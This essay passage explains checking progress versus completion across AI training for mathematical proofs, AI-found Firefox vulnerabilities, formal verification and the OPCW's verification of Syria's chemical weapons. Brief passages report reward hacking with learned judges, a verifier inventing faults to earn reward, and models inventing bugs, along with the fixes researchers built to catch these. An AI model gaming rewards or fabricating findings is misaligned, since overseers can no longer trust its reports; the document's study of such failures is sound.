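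Researchers call a reward sparse when almost every attempt earns nothing. Training then stalls, as it would in the leap-year example if no attempt passed every test. But the number of attempts needed falls quickly as the model improves. If the model has a 0.5 probability of making each choice correctly, a complete proof takes about 1,000 attempts. At 0.9, it takes about three. Developers can therefore train a model on easier problems until it succeeds often enough on harder ones to learn from them.

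AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used this approach with Lean as the source of reward. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how it was trained on about 80 million formal statements, most of them machine translations of problems written in ordinary language. When a competition problem was too hard, the system generated many variants, some easier, and trained on those first. This gave it successes to learn from, although nobody could check whether an unfinished proof of the original problem was making progress. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest.

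### Experiments on rewarding answers and steps

Most experiments have used problems with a known numerical answer, which are easier to score than proofs. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school word problems. A model that imitated people's step-by-step solutions got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, while one rewarded only for correct final answers got 23.5% wrong.

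The two models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with a correct answer, 11.4% of the first model's contained a faulty step, against 19.8% of the second's. These solutions resemble the 17 × 6 example, where two mistakes cancelled. Rewarding answers therefore produced nearly as many correct answers, but less reliable working.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, studied harder problems from school mathematics competitions. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and trained a process reward model, a model that scores each step. They compared it with an outcome reward model, which learns from final answers alone. For each of 500 test problems, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions, and each method selected one:

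| Method of selection | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The process reward model did best, but it was choosing among finished solutions, not training the model that wrote them. If every step of a finished solution is valid and the last one states the answer, the answer is right, so checking the steps amounts to checking completion. Validity counts for less in an unfinished solution, so the same scores may not help a model decide what to try next. Labellers could mark a step "neutral" if it was valid but a poor idea, but the result changed little whether the researchers counted these steps as good or bad.

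In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure progress as the change a step makes in the chance that a solver, continuing from there, reaches the right answer. If the solver succeeds in 4 of 16 continuations before a step and in 8 of 16 after it, the step scores 0.25. A valid but useless rewriting scores about zero. Training with these rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than training with an outcome reward model.

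This measures progress, but only on problems the solver can sometimes finish. In the ten-choice example, a right first choice raises a random solver's chance of success from one in 10 billion to one in a billion. Sixteen continuations would almost certainly all fail, whether they started before or after that choice.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports more success with rewarding final answers than with scoring steps. The company trained a model with rewards for correct answers and for the required format, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers also tried process reward models, which score individual steps, but found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and using a learned judge made reward hacking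 more likely. The model could solve some of the problems before this training, so its rewards were less sparse than in the ten-choice example.

Checking for a correct final number doesn't help when the task is to write a proof. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that reads a whole proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first the verifier could earn a reward for the right score even if it invented faults to justify it. DeepSeek then trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, which raised the rated quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96.

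The verifier's scores then served as rewards for training a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for identifying a flaw than for falsely claiming success. Using a lot of computation per problem, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The verifier checks only completion, since it judges a proof after it is written. It is less reliable than Lean because it uses a model's judgement instead of fixed rules. The results still show that a developer can train a strong prover without scoring unfinished proofs.

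### When outcomes are enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from total scores need not require many more attempts than learning from a score for each step. The number of extra attempts grows at most as a fixed power of the number of steps, not exponentially. This theorem seems to conflict with the ten-choice example.

The theorem assumes that the data cover what a good strategy would do. For each situation and action, the relevant ratio is how often the good strategy would produce that pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data. The largest of these ratios, *C*, must be moderate, because the number of attempts needed grows with *C*. The learner can then look for step scores that add up to the totals it has seen, and use them as if a judge had supplied them.

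Suppose we change the ten-choice example so that each attempt receives a score for the number of right choices, such as 7 out of 10, without any indication of which seven are right. The model can then change one choice at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. It needs at most 91 attempts, because after the first attempt it makes up to nine changes for each of the ten choices. Random attempts include each option a tenth of the time, so *C* is only 10.

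In the original example, a tenth right choice earns something only if the first nine were also right. A good strategy always makes all ten right choices, while random attempts do so once in 10 billion, so *C* is 10 billion. The theorem therefore allows a search as long as the one in the example, and the two are consistent.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie compare ways of learning from the same data, but the check that cuts the search to 100 tries changes which data the model collects. Once the first choice passes the check, the model can start every later attempt from there. Step scores on a fixed set of random attempts would not help much, because almost none of those attempts would get past the first few choices.

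## Removing security flaws, where only progress can be checked

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, for example to read a user's files. Developers can count the flaws they have repaired but not those that remain, so they can't confirm that they have removed them all. A finished proof is different because it ends with the theorem, so a computer can confirm that the work is done.

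Anyone can confirm that a security flaw has been found by running an input that makes the program fail, though the person searching may get no reliable sign beforehand of being close. Removing every flaw is the opposite kind of task. Each repair is progress that can be checked, but nobody can check that the work is complete, because the number of flaws is unknown. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, did both kinds of work on an unusual scale in 2026.

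### How Mozilla confirmed the flaws

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, began the work with a two-week search for flaws. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first had it look for known flaws in old versions of Firefox. It reproduced many of them, but some might have been in its training data, so the researchers then had it search the current version, where any flaw it found would be new.

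Claude reported its first flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. One Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate machine running the latest version, and two more confirmed it. By the time they had sent the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, even crashes that might not matter for security.

Claude went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities and the remaining 90 were other bugs (The Hacker News, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of the vulnerabilities high-severity, meaning ordinary browsing is enough to trigger them. Those 14 are almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

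Mozilla could handle this many reports because they came with test cases, small inputs that reproduce the failure. A few months earlier, AI-written bug reports had mostly been a nuisance to software projects because they looked plausible, were often wrong, and took far longer to check than to produce. In Mozilla's own early experiments, older models only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful.

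Mozilla then built a system in which the model has to write a test case and run it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the core of the instruction as "there is a bug in this part of the code, please find it". The model receives this instruction whether or not the code contains a bug, so it could easily invent one. An invented bug won't make the test fail, so the system can discard it.

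In April Mozilla used this system with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's releases that month fixed 423 security bugs in all, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423, and Mozilla had found the rest with AI models or older methods. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

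A test case proves that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker could use it, and Mozilla usually doesn't check whether one could. It rates a flaw as high-severity if the program misuses memory in certain recognisable ways, and assumes that someone with enough effort could turn any such flaw into an attack. Mozilla would rather repair some harmless flaws than dismiss a dangerous one, and it spends the time it saves on finding more. A single flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website inside a sandbox, a compartment with few privileges.

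### Checking a repair

After a repair, developers need to rerun the original test case to see whether the failure is gone, and run the program's test suite to see whether the repair broke anything else. Ben Asher and colleagues built tools that let an AI model run both tests while it works on a repair, and found that this greatly improved the results.

A repair that passes both tests may still be unsound. It might block the one input in the test case but leave the underlying mistake, so that a slightly different input still causes the failure. It might also introduce a new flaw that no test covers. Ben Asher and colleagues call passing both tests a minimum requirement and advise maintainers to review AI-written repairs as closely as anyone else's. The number of repairs is therefore a good measure of progress only if most of them are sound.

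Sometimes developers can remove a whole group of flaws at once. Security researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox with the same general method, and Mozilla changed the browser's design to block that method instead of repairing each case. Mozilla later saw in the logs of its AI searches that the models had tried the method many times and failed. These failed attempts are better evidence of progress than a count of repairs because they cover flaws that nobody had found individually, but they apply to only one method of attack.

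### "The defects are finite"

Mozilla announced the 271 repairs in an optimistic post, *The zero-days are numbered*. (A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's developers.) The post says the industry had long regarded eliminating every usable flaw as unrealistic. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Skilled people could also find flaws that automatic tools missed, which gave an advantage to an attacker willing to pay for months of expert work.

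Mozilla says AI removes attackers' advantage by making every flaw cheap to find. It had found no type of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot, and it said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model did. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would finally be able to find them all.

The first half of this is true of any given version of Firefox, because its code is finite. But as in proofreading, nothing signals when no flaws are left. Mozilla's comparison of people and models covers only flaws that one or the other has found, so it gives no information about flaws that both miss.

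The number of bugs also changes as developers add code. According to a footnote to the post, AI-written software could become too complex for people to understand, and its bugs could become harder to find as fast as bug-finding tools improve. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, though it was pleased with the direction.

Firefox continued to receive large numbers of repairs through the autumn. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that the 27 October release fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity. In early November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, with repeatable tests to support them, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161*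 (2026) counts another 110 repairs in Firefox 161, released on 24 November.

These figures are hard to compare over time because the way of counting has changed. Security teams give publicly known flaws an identifying number, called a CVE. Mozilla used to group many of its own discoveries under one number, so 316 bugs in Firefox 150 appeared as three entries. It now publishes most of them separately, and it releases a new version every two weeks. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to assign numbers to flaws they find themselves.

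Even a consistent count would be hard to interpret. A drop in repairs could mean that Firefox has fewer flaws left or that Mozilla searched less. A rise could mean that the new code is worse or that the models have improved.

### Estimating what remains from overlap

Statistical methods can estimate how many flaws remain. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since the 1990s, with independent reviewers in place of the two catches.

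Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it was equally good at finding the other flaws, its 50 are about half of the total, so the program has about 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70, so about 30 remain unfound. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

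| Flaws found by both teams | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 85 | 315 |
| 20 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The estimate is rough even when the method's assumptions hold. With an overlap of 20, a standard 95% range for the total is about 76 to 121, so anywhere from 6 to 51 flaws could remain unfound.

A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on the teams working independently and on every flaw being about equally easy to find. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, and 100 of them are in code that neither team's tools can reach. The teams could still find 40 and 50 flaws, with 20 in common, and estimate a total of 100. They would expect 30 more flaws when 130 remained. If the teams instead divide the code between them, they find few flaws in common because they looked in different places, and the estimate is too high.

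For years Mozilla relied heavily on fuzzing to find flaws in Firefox. Fuzzing runs a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures, and it reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Two fuzzers with the same blind spot would have found many of the same flaws, and their overlap would have suggested that few remained. But some of the flaws Claude found had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years.

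It helps to use different kinds of finder, such as a fuzzer, a human expert and models from two companies, but they all have to search the same version of the program. The 81 flaws OpenAI found can't be compared in this way with the 271 Anthropic found, because Mozilla had repaired Anthropic's before announcing them. A model searching a later version could not find those again, so a lack of overlap would not show how many flaws were left.

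### Estimating what remains from rare behaviours

The second estimate needs only one tester. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating software testing as species discovery. A fuzzer can record what the program does with each input, such as which part of the code it runs, just as an ecologist records the species of each animal in a sample. Each distinct behaviour counts as a species. Ecologists already had methods for estimating how much they had not yet seen, and Böhme applied them to programs.

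The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour. It divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of tests. If a million tests have shown 20 behaviours exactly once, the chance is about 1 in 50,000.

Exactly 20 of the million tests showed a behaviour that no other test showed. If each test shows one behaviour, those 20 are the only ones that would have surprised someone who had seen only the other tests. The next test is drawn in the same way, so its chance of showing a new behaviour is about 20 in a million.

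This estimate gives the chance that one more test will show something new, not the number of behaviours still unseen. A chance of 1 in 50,000 could come from one unseen behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 tests, or from 1,000 unseen behaviours that each occur once in 50 million. Most new behaviours are also not flaws. The estimate is most useful for deciding whether to continue. At 1,000 tests a second, a fuzzer with these results would find something new in about a minute on average, so stopping would be premature.

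Rare behaviours soon take a lot of computing to find. Böhme and Brandon Falk ran fuzzers on about 300 programs and reported in 2020 that doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in about half the time. Finding more flaws in the same time is much harder, because each equal increase in the number of flaws found requires several times as many machines. When a fuzzer stops finding flaws, the program may therefore still contain some that would take far more machines or time to find.

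The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every test is a random draw from the same set of possible inputs. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption because they concentrate on variations of earlier inputs that revealed something new. Böhme and two colleagues found in 2021 that the usual estimates of remaining risk are far too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing even though reaching a safe level of risk would take many times longer.

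Attackers break it more thoroughly. Suppose a program fails only when a 32-digit binary number in its input has one particular value. A random test hits that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million tests will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will not reflect the flaw. Someone who reads the code may notice the value immediately. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its published repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that a freely available model could do this with Firefox before the repair reached users.

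### Proving a program correct

Formal verification uses proof instead of testing, which avoids having to estimate how many flaws remain. Developers write a specification of exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code does that and nothing else. A proof checker such as Lean confirms every step of the proof.

A proof can cover cases that nobody tests. Suppose a program reads a list of *n* items, and a counter *i* holds the position of the next item, starting from 0. The last item is at position *n* − 1, and reading beyond it is a common source of security flaws. If the program continues only while *i* < *n*, it never reads past the end, however long the list is. If the programmer wrote *i* ≤ *n* by mistake, the proof would fail at *i* = *n*, where the program would read past the last item.

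The best-known case is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the part that has full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues used a proof checker called Isabelle to complete a proof about seL4's 8,700 lines of C, an older language that does little to prevent memory errors. They proved that the specification allows everything the C code does. It follows that the code never reads memory outside the proper limits, never loops forever, and is free of several other common faults.

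Testing and everyday use had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and work on the proof exposed another 144. The finished proof gave the team a completion check, which no amount of testing could have provided, for the claim that the code matches its specification. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, the kernel stops one program from changing or reading another's data without permission.

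### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof covered the C code but took several other things for granted:

- the compiler, which translates the C into instructions for the processor
- about 600 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions
- the code that starts the kernel
- the hardware itself

In 2013 members of the team removed the compiler from this list, for one type of processor, by checking that the compiled program also matched the C code. The hardware is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in common processors that can leak secrets through tiny differences in timing. seL4's proofs about secrecy did not cover timing, so a processor could leak data this way without contradicting any of them.

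In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter in practice by examining three verified systems that coordinate work among several computers. They found bugs in all three, 16 in total. None was in the parts whose design the developers had proved correct. Most were where the verified code interacted with something unverified, such as the operating system or the network, and a few were in the specifications and the verification tools.

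A specification can also omit something that matters. A proof checker cannot detect this, just as it cannot check whether a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what mathematicians intend. Verification therefore replaces the task of removing every flaw with the task of proving a stated property under stated assumptions, whose completion can be checked. Only progress can be checked in finding what the statement omits, because reviewers can find omissions but can't show that none are left. But the list of assumptions is much shorter than the code, and people can examine it item by item.

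### What verification costs

The seL4 team spent about 2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, including 9 on reusable tools and methods. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, calculated that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a day of work for each line of code. At that rate, a proof for a 10-million-line program would take more than 20,000 person-years, and the developers would have to repair it whenever they changed the code.

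Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make verification cheap enough for ordinary software, since nobody has to trust the model that writes a checked proof. He already looks right about writing proofs. The original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 85 times as long as seL4's proof, and the much shorter rewrite followed within days. Line counts in different proof languages are not strictly comparable, but writing proof code is clearly no longer the obstacle it was in 2009.

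The saving on a whole verified system is probably smaller, because someone still has to decide what the program should do, state it precisely and describe how the hardware behaves. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the main difficulty. A model can draft the specification, but if it also writes the code, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, as can happen when a model writes its own tests.

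Developers can also settle for proving less. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors, at least outside blocks marked "unsafe". Mozilla was an early user of Rust, but much of Firefox is written in C++, an older language, and in April Mozilla wrote that it could not stop everything to rewrite decades of that code. Sumner ported Bun to Rust the following month, so such a rewrite may have become easier sooner than Mozilla expected, although Firefox is far larger than Bun.

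Mozilla has used formally verified code for some of Firefox's cryptography since 2017. Cryptographic functions have short, exact specifications, because published standards define the output for each input. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a whole browser, which also has to display badly written web pages the way people expect.

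## Destroying Syria's chemical weapons, where the checked party may hide the rest

Inspectors can confirm that a particular chemical weapon is gone, but not that it was the last, because a government that wants to keep some can move them, bury them or leave them out of its reports. Statistical estimates of unfound software flaws don't help here. A flaw in Firefox stays where it is while people search for it, and the estimates don't allow for anyone hiding things from the search.

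In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. It then agreed, under Russian and American pressure, to give up its chemical weapons to avert air strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members obey the treaty.

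### What Syria declared and what inspectors saw destroyed

Each member of the convention writes its own declaration of what it has. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, some 1,230 unfilled munitions and 27 production facilities. It named 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Inspectors went to the sites, compared what they found with the declaration, sealed equipment and containers, and watched Syrian crews destroy the machinery. Fighting kept them away from one site near Aleppo, so Syrian staff filmed it with a sealed camera that recorded the place and time. By June 2014 ships had carried the last of the declared chemicals out of the country. The crew of the American ship Cape Ray neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in four countries destroyed most of the rest. The work ended in January 2016.

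OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, confirms that all the chemicals removed in 2014 and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed. It also says that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

Both statements are true because the tonnes destroyed measured progress against a list that Syria had written. If Syria had hidden another 130 tonnes, the inspectors would still have reported 100% of the declared chemicals destroyed, but the true share would have been 1,300 out of 1,430, or 91%. If it had hidden 1,300 tonnes, the true share would have been 50%. A government can improve this kind of score by declaring less.

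An honest declaration can lower the measured share of weapons facilities destroyed. In June 2026 Syria's new government declared one more production facility, which changed the count of destroyed facilities from 27 out of 27 to 27 out of 28. Disarmament had advanced even though the share fell, much as the work on Bun had advanced when its count of compiler errors rose.

### Amendments and attacks

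Syria began amending its declaration almost at once, and during 2014 it added four facilities it had left out, including one connected with the poison ricin. By 2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times, often after inspectors had confronted it with evidence. The OPCW has listed 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and counts only seven as settled. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria never declared or that nobody has verified.

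The attacks also continued. In spring 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals left the country, Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Ltamenah and then on Khan Shaykhun, where about 90 people died. They also used chlorine on other towns. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) summarises the latest finding, published in January, that there are "reasonable grounds" to believe a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

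A sarin attack is stronger evidence of concealment than a chlorine attack. Waterworks use chlorine, so a country can own it legally, and a chlorine attack breaks the convention without showing that anyone hid a stockpile. Sarin has no such everyday use, so a government that drops it after giving up its whole declared stock must have kept some or kept the means to make more.

Checking the stock Syria had declared helped to establish the source of the sarin from Khan Shaykhun and to expose what Syria had left off its list. Inspectors had taken samples of Syria's sarin ingredients before destroying them. When investigators from the UN and the OPCW analysed the Khan Shaykhun sarin, they found impurities that matched those samples.

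In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. A chemical attack can reveal that a declaration is incomplete, though that is a terrible way to find out, and even a year without attacks would not have shown that Syria had declared everything.

### Correct and complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A traveller who declares one bottle of whisky while carrying a second in a coat pocket has made a correct declaration but not a complete one.

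Inspectors can confirm that the list is correct by checking every item, since the list is finite, but they can only disprove that it is complete, by finding something undeclared.

The IAEA learned this in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in the same complex where the agency had been checking declared material and finding it in order. The agency now asks for much more before it draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use:

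1. The country must have a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material, and an additional protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors wider rights.
2. Under the protocol it must describe activities that involve little or no nuclear material, such as fuel research, uranium mining and the manufacture of specialised equipment.
3. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there.
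4. Analysts compare the declarations with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments, to see whether they describe a consistent nuclear programme.
5. The agency follows up the inconsistencies, and draws the conclusion only if none of them still points to undeclared material or activity.

Even then, the agency reports only that it has found "no indication" of undeclared material, a conclusion it has reached for a little over 70 countries and reviews every year. For a country without the protocol, it vouches only for the declared material.

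Assad's Syria never brought an additional protocol into force. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, and in 2008 IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium there. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and refused most further access. The agency learned much more in August 2026, when Syria's new government told it about another site. The IAEA has reported 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal, according to Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the agency has concluded that the reactor was nearly finished and could have produced material for weapons. The particles found in 2008 had shown that Syria's account was wrong, but they could not lead inspectors to the uranium.

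### What a random inspection can find

Inspectors rarely have time to visit every site on a long list, so they may choose some at random. Suppose the list has *N* sites, *r* of them contain a violation, and inspectors visit *n*. If they always recognise a violation when they see one, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible selection of *n* sites, and the top counts the selections that contain only clean sites. The fraction is therefore the chance that the inspectors miss every violation.

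If 5 of 100 sites have violations and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have about a 32% chance of missing every violation and about a 68% chance of finding at least one. To raise the chance of finding one to 95%, they would have to visit 45 sites. Random choice matters because the host can't know in advance which sites to clean up.

The formula covers only the sites on the list. A government that intends to cheat can keep its violations at places it never declared:

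| Where the five violations are | 20 visits | 45 visits | All 100 visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at listed sites | 68% | 95% | 100% |
| One at a listed site, four elsewhere | 20% | 45% | 100% |
| All elsewhere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, *r* is 0, so extra visits make no difference. In the middle row, a full inspection is certain to find one violation and miss the other four. Sampling is a good way to check that a declaration is correct, but a host that expects sampling has a reason to cheat at sites it hasn't declared.

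### Looking beyond the list

Inspectors have other methods, each of which closes a different gap.

| Method | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Declared quantities that don't add up | Where the missing material is, or whether it still exists |
| Environmental samples | Activity that the host denies at a site inspectors can reach | Sites nobody has visited |
| Challenge inspections | Suspect sites that the host left off the list | Sites nobody suspects |
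| Informants and documents | Facts known only to insiders | Whatever the insiders never knew, or lie about |
| Intelligence | Sites the host conceals from inspectors | Hidden work that leaves no visible sign |

In material accounting, inspectors add up what a country made or imported, subtract what it used or destroyed, and compare the result with what is left. In the 1990s UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of them. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons. A month later the man who had run the weapons programmes, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling weapons with the agents, and it handed over a huge store of documents.

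Samples can contradict a host country's account even after a clean-up. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium, a possible bomb material, only once, in 1990. But traces from its laboratory indicated that it had done so in several different years.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The host can't refuse, though it may restrict what inspectors see, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit by a three-quarters vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. In Syria, the council's 2013 decision gave inspectors a similar right to visit sites named by other governments, but those governments had to know which sites to name, and inspectors had to reach them during a civil war.

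A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to detect any violations. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden programme. If a search with a 90% chance of detecting such a programme finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 2%. If the search had only a 10% chance of detecting it, the chance falls to about 18%. Visiting only declared sites would leave it near 20% if the country keeps its violations elsewhere.

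Gaps in the accounts can also mislead, because a government that has disarmed may be unable to prove it. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so in 2002 it could not show what had become of them. The American and British governments treated the gap as evidence of hidden stockpiles. After they invaded in 2003, searchers found scattered old munitions but no stockpiles.

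### What inspectors have learned since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. It had little reason to protect the old government's secrets, but it did not know all of them. It also still has to write the declaration. The organisation's director-general explains that inspectors help Syria prepare the inventory and the new declarations, which then need verification (OPCW, 2025). Syria lacked the money and technical means to destroy what it might find.

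Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By May inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, and at least four of those appeared to be ones Syria should have declared. That proportion is not a reliable estimate for the remaining locations, because inspectors did not choose their visits at random and would naturally start with the most suspicious.

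Samples from buried, decaying barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Syrian officials handed over dozens of boxes of documents, and former weapons experts told inspectors more about what the old government had left out. In early May a team went to several high-priority undeclared sites in Syria's northern coastal and central areas. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) lists more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, an additive that had already linked the government to earlier sarin attacks.

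Syria declared the finds in June. According to *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the Security Council's September meeting, inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the new declaration, then verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were the first chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, but of a type that could carry sarin.

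On 24 November, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a team had identified what it believed to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Two days later, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). Both articles come from Syria's state news agency.

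Syria's cooperation has not made it possible to check whether its declaration is complete. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that the declaration will ever be "100-percent accurate". Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have destroyed both weapons and evidence of them. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

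### Restoring Syria's rights before the work was complete

In 2021, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights until it declared all its remaining chemical weapons and resolved every outstanding issue in its declaration. Nobody could verify with certainty that Syria had declared everything, although the director-general could have reported that no known issue remained.

In November 2025 the members changed the rule to let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". By May 2026 Syria had not completed any of the required measures, but the council restored the rights by consensus that July, after the May discoveries and Syria's amended declaration.

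The change was reasonable. The old rule would have kept penalizing the new government for Assad's concealment until it had found everything he had hidden. Each discovery also showed that the declaration had been incomplete, so a government that wanted its rights back soon might have preferred to find less. The new rule rewards discoveries. However, members may treat a restored vote as a sign that the search is over and stop paying for it.

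Russia's delegate, however, told the Security Council in September that the OPCW's staff had spent more than ten years politicising the case and artificially dragging it out. The weapons found in May are strong evidence against this, since they were the kind of thing inspectors had said was missing.

### Whether the mission succeeded

The best argument for the mission is that it removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria in about nine months, during a civil war in which Islamic State and other armed groups were seizing territory. Air strikes could not have destroyed the chemicals as safely, and might have released some of them. If the chemicals had stayed, Assad could have used them, and any left in December 2024 would have been in depots when his army collapsed. The known sarin attacks after 2014 killed far fewer people than the attack on Ghouta, perhaps partly because Assad had much less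 sarin left.

Syria declared about 18 times as many munitions in 2013 as were found in May. That is weak evidence that the hidden part was small, because it counts only what inspectors have found so far, and the 19 open issues concern potentially large quantities.

Abdulghany argues against the mission, calling the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud that inspectors suspected but could not prove. The agreement ended the immediate threat of American air strikes, and Assad kept enough sarin, or the ingredients for it, to kill again. He also continued to use chlorine, which removing the declared stock did not prevent. On this view, Assad gave up the weapons he could spare and gained time to win the war.

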